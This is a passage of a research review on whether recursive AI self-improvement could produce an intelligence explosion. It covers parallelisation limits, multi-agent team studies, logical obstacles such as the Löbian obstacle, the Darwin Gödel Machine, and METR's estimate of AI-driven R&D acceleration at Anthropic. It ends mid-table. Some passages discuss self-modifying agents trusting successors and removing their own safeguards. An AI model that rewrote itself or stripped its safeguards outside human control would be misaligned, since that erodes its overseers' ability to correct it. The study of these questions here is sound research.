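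The value of λ is hard to estimate because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, its effect is difficult to separate from that of ideas getting harder to find. For the whole economy, the paper assumes that research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1.25 per cent, which gives a ratio λ/β of about 0.31. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 fits those figures, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at first become a hundred times as fast in the first case and ten times as fast in the second. Past growth was gradual, so it is weak evidence of what a sudden jump would do. λ may also fall as the workforce grows, if researchers first divide up the tasks that are easiest to divide.

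Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes the loss from work that has to happen in order. If a share f of a job can be split among n agents and the rest can't be split at all, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/n]

Thorstad's point about a process that can speed up at most tenfold is the case where f is 0.9. The table compares the law with a λ of 0.5:

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | 5% serial work | 50% serial work |
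|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 16.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 19.96 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 20 | 2 |

If even 5 per cent of a task must be done serially, adding agents can speed it up at most twentyfold. A single agent a hundred times as fast would also speed up the serial part, so it would finish in a hundredth of the time in every column.

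Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had twenty small programming tasks, of which 18, ten or four were independent of the others. For five agents, the law limits the speed-up to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. When the experimenters assigned the tasks in advance, the gains were largest with 18 independent tasks, smaller with ten, and almost none with four. Even with 18, the teams generally fell short of the limit.

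The teams did much worse when the agents chose their own tasks. The median team then worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned tasks. Agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the ones they depended on were finished. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The one advantage was that fast agents could pick up work from slow ones instead of waiting for them.

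Communication also takes time. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs that might need to exchange messages. Making one agent the coordinator reduces this to 99 links, but the others may then have to wait for it.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

The λ column in the table has no upper limit. Most models of recursive self-improvement likewise allow progress at any given moment to be as fast as we like, given enough researchers. The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), an analysis for Epoch AI. He gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity today's engineers couldn't double in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

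Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, do it in parallel and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes at once. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents would be another. The effective research input is the number of researchers or the number who can work usefully at once with this technology, whichever is smaller.

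The outcome depends on how fast the second number grows. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual result holds. If it grows somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

We can put illustrative numbers on these cases with Jones's equation, using λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3. Suppose that AI labour is proportional to A, but that the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once is proportional to A^m. When this limit binds, the exponent on A is 1 + λm − β:

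| m | Exponent | Each doubling of A takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 19% less time than the last |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 10% less time |
| 0.5 | 1 | the same time |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 11% more time |

Nobody has measured m. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of the number of researchers, so a shortage of researchers held progress back more than limits on parallel work did. If so, historical data can show that λ is greater than β without showing where the limit on parallel work lies. Such data can still rule out an explosion in this model, because a loop that fizzles with unlimited parallel work also fizzles with less.

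AI research has both kinds of bottleneck. A training run is a long chain of calculations, each depending on the one before. More chips allow more runs, but they shorten the chain only up to a point. A company couldn't skip the chain by trying every possible model at once, either. Trammell calculates that storing every version of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure far too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. The other bottleneck is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things to do and learn from each other's results.

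AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything its predecessor knew, so it needs no training period. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together, but not to remove the limit on that number. He also lists gains that don't depend on the number of researchers, such as each copy judging better which experiments to run. His analysis therefore weakens the case for an explosion of labour more than the case for an explosion of ability.

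### Many attempts and one checker

Cooperation is easiest when the agents don't need to talk at all. Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a reliable checker recognises a correct solution. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a chance p = 0.001 of success, a hundred attempts succeed about 9.5 per cent of the time, a thousand 63 per cent, and five thousand 99.3 per cent. For a hard problem, the chance of success at first rises almost in proportion to the number of agents, so little effort is wasted. Once success is nearly certain, extra agents add almost nothing.

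Without a good checker, much of this gain disappears. If the checker also accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Computers can check formal proofs very reliably, but for a theory of history, a person might have to read all thousand attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the agent has a 0.2 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 0.1 per cent, but a thousand attempts at each problem solve only 43 per cent of them, and no number of attempts can solve more than half. Copies of one model are likely to have this weakness because they all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

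### Voting and shared errors

When there is no checker, agents can vote. In 1785, Condorcet worked out when this helps. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and voters err independently, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right 2 per cent of the time. With more than two possible answers, voting can work even if each voter is right less than half the time, as long as the correct answer gets more votes than any other.

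Voting therefore doesn't help with the problems where repeated attempts are most useful. If only one agent in a thousand finds the proof, the other 999 will outvote it.

Shared errors weaken voting too. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to convert N agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective team size = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

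Here ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers are correlated, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred agents are worth about nine independent ones, and no team, however large, is worth more than ten. This ceiling disappears only if the correlation falls as the team grows.

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 agents, each a small model. Each agent answered a question, received its teammates' answers and could then revise its own in two further rounds. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the agents' answers had a correlation of about 0.97 before any discussion, and 30 agents gave roughly as much variety as 1.2 independent ones. On arithmetic problems, agents that reconsidered without relevant answers from teammates gave as much variety as about 6 independent agents, but discussion reduced this to 1.8.

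Discussion corrected some individual mistakes. But agents improved almost as much when they saw only their own earlier answer, so most of the benefit came from thinking again. On the arithmetic problems, even showing them answers to other questions worked about as well.

Low variety isn't always bad, since agents that are all correct also agree, but these agents' mistakes overlapped too. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each answer was right or wrong, they found a fixed ceiling under every condition on the arithmetic problems. Mixing three different models in a team reduced the correlation, while changing how the agents communicated didn't raise the ceiling. These were small models on short questions, so the exact numbers may not apply to leading systems. Trammell makes a similar point about leading systems, suggesting that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster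 progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. He expects companies will eventually be able to train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

### Which tasks gain from a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. They used nine models, four ways of organising a team, and six sets of tasks. The table shows how the worst and best kinds of team did relative to a single agent:

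| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | −11% | +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The average effect of cooperation was −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three steps. Teams split these steps into separate jobs and used up their budget on messages.

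Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. That may be because there was less left to gain, but with only six sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of the single agent's success rate from that of the type of task. If the threshold is real, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, though perhaps not on harder ones.

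These results are limited evidence about an intelligence explosion because the teams had at most four agents and shared about the same total budget as the single agent. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computation among agents, whereas a company with more chips would add agents without taking computation away from the first one.

Other experiments did add agents, and in many of them the gains ran out early. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as teams grew, while their token use rose with the square of team size. One model's accuracy on logic and abstract algebra fell by about 27 per cent when the team grew from one agent to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications had the lowest cost per agent at about eight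 agents. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a team from 10 to 20 agents raised output by about 80 per cent with OpenAI's o3-mini, but not at all with DeepSeek-R1.

Only one of these experiments tested work close to AI research. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, scoring 21 per cent better on one optimisation problem. On the fourth task, which involved training a small language model, the three extra agents brought no gain. Progress flattened as the agents' working sessions grew longer, even when they could communicate. On one of the tasks, a team that periodically cleared its agents' sessions ended 15 per cent ahead of agents that simply worked in parallel.

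### From one agent to a thousand

Larger teams can do better if the job is big enough and the organisation suits it. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, a study from Microsoft Research, gave teams six hours to rebuild large programs without access to the original code. There was no coordinator. Each agent announced which part it would work on, tested its work, merged it into a shared copy and recorded what it had learned for the others. On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose with the size of the team:

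| Agents | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 8 | 20.7% |
| 32 | 26.5% |
| 128 | 28.8% |

Zhan and colleagues went up to 1,024 agents for one of these programs, the document converter pandoc. The share of tests passed rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024. That is about 2.4 percentage points per doubling up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 after that. As the teams grew, agents began to specialise, and some spent their time merging other agents' work.

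These teams chose their own tasks, as the slower teams in Mieczkowski and colleagues' study did. But the programs were far larger than that study's twenty small tasks, the model was newer, and the agents had better ways to avoid duplicating work. In Trammell's terms, *Agensh* is a parallelization technology, and its results suggest that the limit on the number of useful agents can change quickly.

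The gains were still far less than proportional to the number of agents. On pandoc, 8 agents first passed more than 30 per cent of tests at the 90-minute check, and 128 agents did so at the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.4. This estimate is crude because it comes from one program with checks half an hour apart, and it may not carry over to research because the agents were rebuilding a known program.

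None of these experiments compares a hundred copies directly with one agent a hundred times as fast. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, comes closest by giving a formula for the trade-off between the number of agents N and their working time t:

score = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = a · log(1 + bt) · log(1 + cN)

The constants a, b and c have to come from data. If all three were 1, with t in hours and natural logarithms, a hundred agents working for one hour would have a g of 3.2, and so would one agent working for a hundred hours. Ten agents working for ten hours would have a g of 5.7, so balancing agents and hours would be best. But the formula assumes that enough agents can get a perfect score in however short a time. That rules out a serial bottleneck, so a good fit over the range of the data wouldn't show that none exists.

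### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The computer-checked proof shows that these equations can have a singularity in finite time, in the same mathematical sense as the growth equations here. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement, and cost "millions of dollars". One agent would need nearly 200 years to do as much work as 10,000 agents do in a week.

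Mathematics suits large teams of agents because they can try many approaches at once and a computer can check a formal proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents involved as autonomous and working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The result shows that a very large team of agents can solve a major problem quickly, but it doesn't show how much the team's size mattered. OpenAI used an internal model much more capable than its public ones, and nobody has reported how a hundred of the same agents would have done. OpenAI had also set the model to work on the other open Millennium Prize problems, but the announcement concerned only this one. Credit for the solution is also disputed, so it is harder to say how much of the search the agents did themselves.

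Trammell proposes an experiment to measure how the number of agents affects their progress. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. This would show the group size at which extra agents start to repeat each other's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination software. Because the time is short and fixed, the results would mostly reflect λ rather than the growing difficulty of research.

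### Groups that pass the threshold together

Separate groups, such as competing laboratories, can also speed up each other's research by publishing results or selling tools. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends the recursive reproduction number to this case by replacing it with a matrix K. The entry K_ij is the strength of the feedback from group j's gains to group i's research, divided by the rate at which group i's research gets harder.

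Suppose there are two groups. Each has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, so alone its gains would fade. Each also gets 0.4 from the other group's gains:

K = [0.7  0.4; 0.4  0.7]

If both groups gain one unit, each then gains 0.7 from its own progress and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1. This is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which Burtsev calls the network reproduction number. Because it exceeds 1, small gains grow. The table shows what happens if gains arrive in rounds and only group 1 makes the first discovery:

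| Round | Group 1 alone | Group 1 with exchange | Group 2 with exchange | Total with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |

Exchange between two groups raises the dominant eigenvalue only if each group learns from the other. If group 1 learns from group 2 but group 2 learns nothing in return, the eigenvalue is still 0.7 and gains fade. For two groups with 0.7 each, the eigenvalue is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two transfers, so transfers of 0.4 and 0.1 give only 0.9.

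Burtsev compares three imaginary worlds. In the first, laboratories share little, and the leading one is exactly at the threshold. In the second, three groups are each below the threshold but share a great deal, and they put in 20 per cent less effort than those in the first. The third has rival blocs that put in 20 per cent more effort and share unevenly:

| World | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
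|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The rival blocs reach AGI first, but the open groups go from AGI to ASI fastest. Like Burtsev's earlier figures, these are illustrations, not forecasts. The three worlds also differ in how long an improvement takes to feed back into research, so sharing isn't the only cause of the differences in timing.

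The model implies that a regulator or company that checked each laboratory separately could find all of them below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it. This is more likely when the laboratories make different discoveries. If two laboratories found the same improvements at about the same time, neither would learn much from the other, and the 0.4 would be much smaller.

### Cities

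Cities are the best-known case in which people seem to produce more than in proportion to their numbers. The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes and found that many kinds of output follow

Y = Y₀ · N^β

where N is the population. In this equation, β is the scaling exponent, not the rate at which ideas get harder to find. For wages, economic output and other products of social interaction, it was typically about 1.15. A city with twice as many people then produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11 per cent more per person. For new patents in the United States, the exponent was about 1.27. Serious crime also rose faster than population, while the length of roads and cables rose more slowly.

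Bettencourt and colleagues turned this into an equation for growth. A city spends part of its output on maintaining itself and the rest on growing, so

dN/dt = aN^β − bN

If β is above 1 and the city is large enough for the first term to exceed the second, the population becomes infinite in finite time. If we ignore maintenance, a city with β at 1.15 that starts out growing 2 per cent a year would reach this singularity in about 330 years. Bettencourt and colleagues argued that any city would run short of resources before then, and could avoid collapse only through major innovations that restart its growth, with each needed sooner than the last.

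The growth equation is less certain than the data it is based on. The exponent comes from comparing different cities at one time, which doesn't show that a particular city becomes more productive per person as it grows. Skilled and ambitious people also move to large cities, so some of the difference in productivity may come from who lives there rather than from their interaction.

An exponent of 1.15 doesn't contradict a λ below 1, because the two measure different things. People in a large city have had decades to specialise, and they work on many different problems. λ describes what happens when more researchers join the same field at once. A growing population of AI agents could resemble either case, depending on whether the agents learn different things and have different work to do.

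## What can be proved about a machine that designs its successor?

Growth models assume that a machine can build a better successor, and estimate how quickly the improvements follow. Several results in logic and information theory seem to cast doubt on this assumption. They concern idealised machines, such as ones that accept only what they can prove or that receive no input from the outside world. None gives a rate of growth for practical systems.

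### Ranking machines by ordinal numbers

The ordinal numbers extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A sequence of ordinals can increase forever, but any decreasing sequence ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number, and if that number is a million, at most a million more steps are possible.

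Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, used ordinals to rank machines by what they know, whereas the Legg–Hutter measure scores what they do. He began with programs that print other programs. A program's ordinal is the smallest one above the ordinals of everything it prints:

| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 0 |
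| B | A | 1 |
| C | B | 2 |
| D | A, B, C and so on, forever | ω |
| E | D | ω + 1 |

Some programs have no ordinal. A program that prints itself, for example, would need an ordinal larger than its own. Recognising that a complicated program has an ordinal can take mathematical insight, so Alexander ranks a machine by the programs it knows to have one. The machine's rank is the smallest ordinal larger than all of those programs' ordinals.

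His theorem is that if machine X knows the code of machine Y, and also knows that Y is truthful, then X ranks above Y. In the proof, X writes a program P that prints every program Y would ever identify as having an ordinal. X can do this without running Y, by pasting Y's code into P. Since X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything P prints has an ordinal, and therefore that P has one too. P's ordinal equals Y's rank, so X ranks higher.

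If each machine in a line designs its successor alone, knows the successor's code and knows that the successor is truthful, the rank falls with every generation, so the line has to end. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares this to the biological principle that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

A machine can't get round the theorem by copying itself. It can print the copy, but an earlier result by the logician William Reinhardt implies that an idealised machine of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness, so it can't know that the copy is truthful.

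If two designers each write part of a child's code and keep it secret from the other, neither knows the whole code, so the child may outrank both. But if a single machine designed both parents, it might be able to work out the child's code and truthfulness, in which case it would outrank the child.

Alexander offered the theorem in 2019 as evidence against an intelligence explosion. It is weak evidence, because the ranking ignores speed. He accepts that a lower-ranked child could work faster and solve practical problems better than its parent. The theorem also sets no limit on how long a line of successors can be, so a trillion generations could pass before it ended.

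The assumption about truthfulness is even harder to meet. A company that trains a language model has all of the model's code, but it can't know that all the model's mathematical statements are true, because some are false. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the company.

Machines also learn after their designers finish them. Alexander replies that we could tell the parent everything the child has observed and then compare the two. An updated parent may stay ahead if it trusts those observations, but the child could still overtake the parent as it was when it finished the design, which is all an explosion requires.

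### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that acts only on proofs faces a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates it with a simple agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A component that nobody fully trusts suggests another action, along with a proof that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid.

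Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design with a cleverer suggester. The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, since that would mean doing all the successor's thinking itself. It can predict only that the successor will either follow its default or act on a valid proof. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whenever the successor's proof system proves an action is good, the action really is good.

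If a machine and its successor use the same proof system T, the machine can't prove that everything its successor proves is true. If T could prove that everything T proves is true, it could prove that T never proves 0 = 1, which amounts to proving that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 goes further and shows that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can justify trust in its own proofs only when it can already prove the result. In the example, the agent would first have to prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst choice available.

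Giving the agent this trust as an extra axiom makes things worse. Suppose its only goal is for someone to press a button at some point, and it can press the button now or wait. If it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. An agent that trusts such proofs concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The same argument works at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent using ordinary mathematics can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites also prevents this mistake, and a good solution has to allow the rewrites while still preventing the mistake.

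### Ways round the obstacle

One partial solution uses a stack of proof systems. T₀ is ordinary mathematics, T₁ adds the axiom that proofs in T₀ are trustworthy, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T₀, and the sequence has to stop. Starting from a higher system allows more rewrites, but the number is always finite.

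Fallenstein found a better solution that requires less trust. She constructed an endless sequence of sound systems in which each proves that the next can be trusted, but only on statements that some property a computer can check holds at every time step. One such property is that the AI has not destroyed the world by then. An agent can use this sequence to justify any number of rewrites.

This is compatible with Alexander's theorem that no such line can go on forever, because his machines have to trust their successors about everything, including which programs have ordinals, and no step-by-step check can settle that. He notes that endless chains of mathematical theories exist, but only in languages weaker than the one his machines use. Together, the two results suggest that trust can continue indefinitely when it is limited to certain questions, but not when it covers everything. Limited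 trust may be enough for a designer who wants a safe and useful successor.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another restriction, which is to let the new version think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

Other researchers replaced proofs with probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that the first attempt, by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2013, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost its original form. According to Everitt and colleagues, a later theory by Scott Garrabrant, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, avoids the obstacle.

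Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it plans all its behaviour at once and only its outward behaviour affects the results. This is because it could get the same results by behaving as the modified version would. The proof is reassuring for those worried that an agent would remove its own safeguards, but it doesn't show that the agent can trust a successor that thinks of things it can't.

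For agents that decide one step at a time, Demski and colleagues' first theorem also requires that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and describe all their results as sketches.

The obstacle limits what an agent can justify by proof, but it doesn't limit what the agent can build. Human engineers improve computers without first proving that the new ones will be better. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI's recent success came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect future systems to use it when they need to be almost certain about a successor's code. If so, the obstacle mainly hinders developers who insist on that certainty, and less cautious ones could move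 faster.

### Can a closed program gain information?

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside help. He ruled out giving them information about how to improve, or making random changes and selecting among them with a test the agents hadn't chosen. His later work on self-improving programs led to a bound on how much information they can gain.

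The bound uses K, the shortest-program length from the Legg–Hutter formula, here applied to a program's own state. Suppose a program runs without any input or random numbers, and may rewrite itself as it goes. To reproduce its state after t steps, we need only the original program and the number t. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so

K(state after t steps) ≤ K(original program) + log₂ t + smaller terms

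A program running a billion steps a second takes about 32 years to run 10^18 steps. In that time it can gain only about 60 bits, less than eight characters of ordinary text.

Even this small gain needn't be useful. In the same discussion, Peter de Blanc (2008) described a machine that builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. The machines in the resulting line are all different, and only finitely many machines have a K below any given level. Some machine in the line must therefore build one more complex than itself, even though only the model number changes.

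Performance can also rise a great deal while K hardly changes. A table of the best move in every chess position would be too large for any computer to store, yet its K is tiny because a short program could in principle compute it from the rules, though it would take far too long to run. Getting better at chess means finding ways to play well in the time available, and the bound doesn't restrict this. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. Its random choices during training added information in Mahoney's sense, but none of that information was about chess.

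The bound does matter for facts that the starting program doesn't imply, such as which patients in a clinical trial recovered. But AI systems aren't closed, because they read text, run experiments and receive test results. One short sentence can contain more new information than the closed program could gain in those 32 years.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that changes its own program only after proving that the change would be useful. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* describes how the machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its whole program and its goal. Part of the program searches systematically for such proofs, and when it finds one, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search.

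The Gödel machine's design guarantees that each change is an improvement, as long as the axioms are true. It doesn't guarantee that the next proof exists, or limit how long the search for it takes. The machine could spend a thousand years looking for its first rewrite, so we can't infer the speed of an explosion from the guarantee.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle also affects Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent, so it can't prove this of a successor that uses the same system. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a machine that kept one might by luck approve the best possible action. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite would be strictly better.

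Practical benefits are also hard to prove for more ordinary reasons. A new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how their underlying models were trained. Narrower properties may still be practical to prove. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof that the system keeps certain properties, and argues that better verification tools and language models make this idea worth revisiting.

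### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and its scaffold. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to the scaffold. The system then tests the new version and, if it can still edit code, adds it to an archive of all earlier versions. Any version in the archive may become the next parent, but those with high scores and few offspring are most likely to be chosen.

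After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The discoveries were fairly ordinary, such as viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

Two comparisons help to explain the gains. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. When the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

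Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents under conditions for which the system hadn't optimised them:

| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

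The improvements therefore carried over to other models and tasks, though they sometimes lost much of their value. Choosing the best of many agents also favours lucky ones. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark.

This is real recursive self-improvement, but of a limited kind. The language model never changed, so all the gains came from the scaffold, and Ord expects gains of that kind to run out quickly. The system also couldn't change how it chose parents or managed the archive. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, and the best agent fell short of the leading commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether longer runs would bring further gains. We also can't tell from the scores whether improvement would accelerate, because they can't rise above 100 per cent.

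Later systems relaxed some of these limits. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, because an agent that scores well may have descendants that do poorly. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, instead of between rounds of testing. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved in several fields.

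Letting the agent retrain its own language model would be the largest step, but Zhang and colleagues left it to future work because of the computation it needs. Retraining would remove the limit of a fixed model, though each round would take at least as long as a training run.

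## How fast is measured AI performance growing, and is AI the cause?

AI companies already use each model to help build the next, although people still direct the work. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much this speeds up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, but Anthropic redacted most of the material behind it.

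### Inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks.

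The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. One changes the assumed distribution of difficulty across tasks, which in effect stretches or compresses the scale.

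When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR also had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone fit a single jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview and growth at the old pace otherwise. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern. But dprkay replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well. Part of the 1.9 may therefore come from one unusually strong model.

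METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Most of its reasons are redacted, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, but readers can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

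Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

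### When did the trends bend?

Other measures also show faster growth, but they don't all speed up at the same time:

| Measure | Earlier trend | Later trend | Ratio | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best models from any company | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 | September 2024 |
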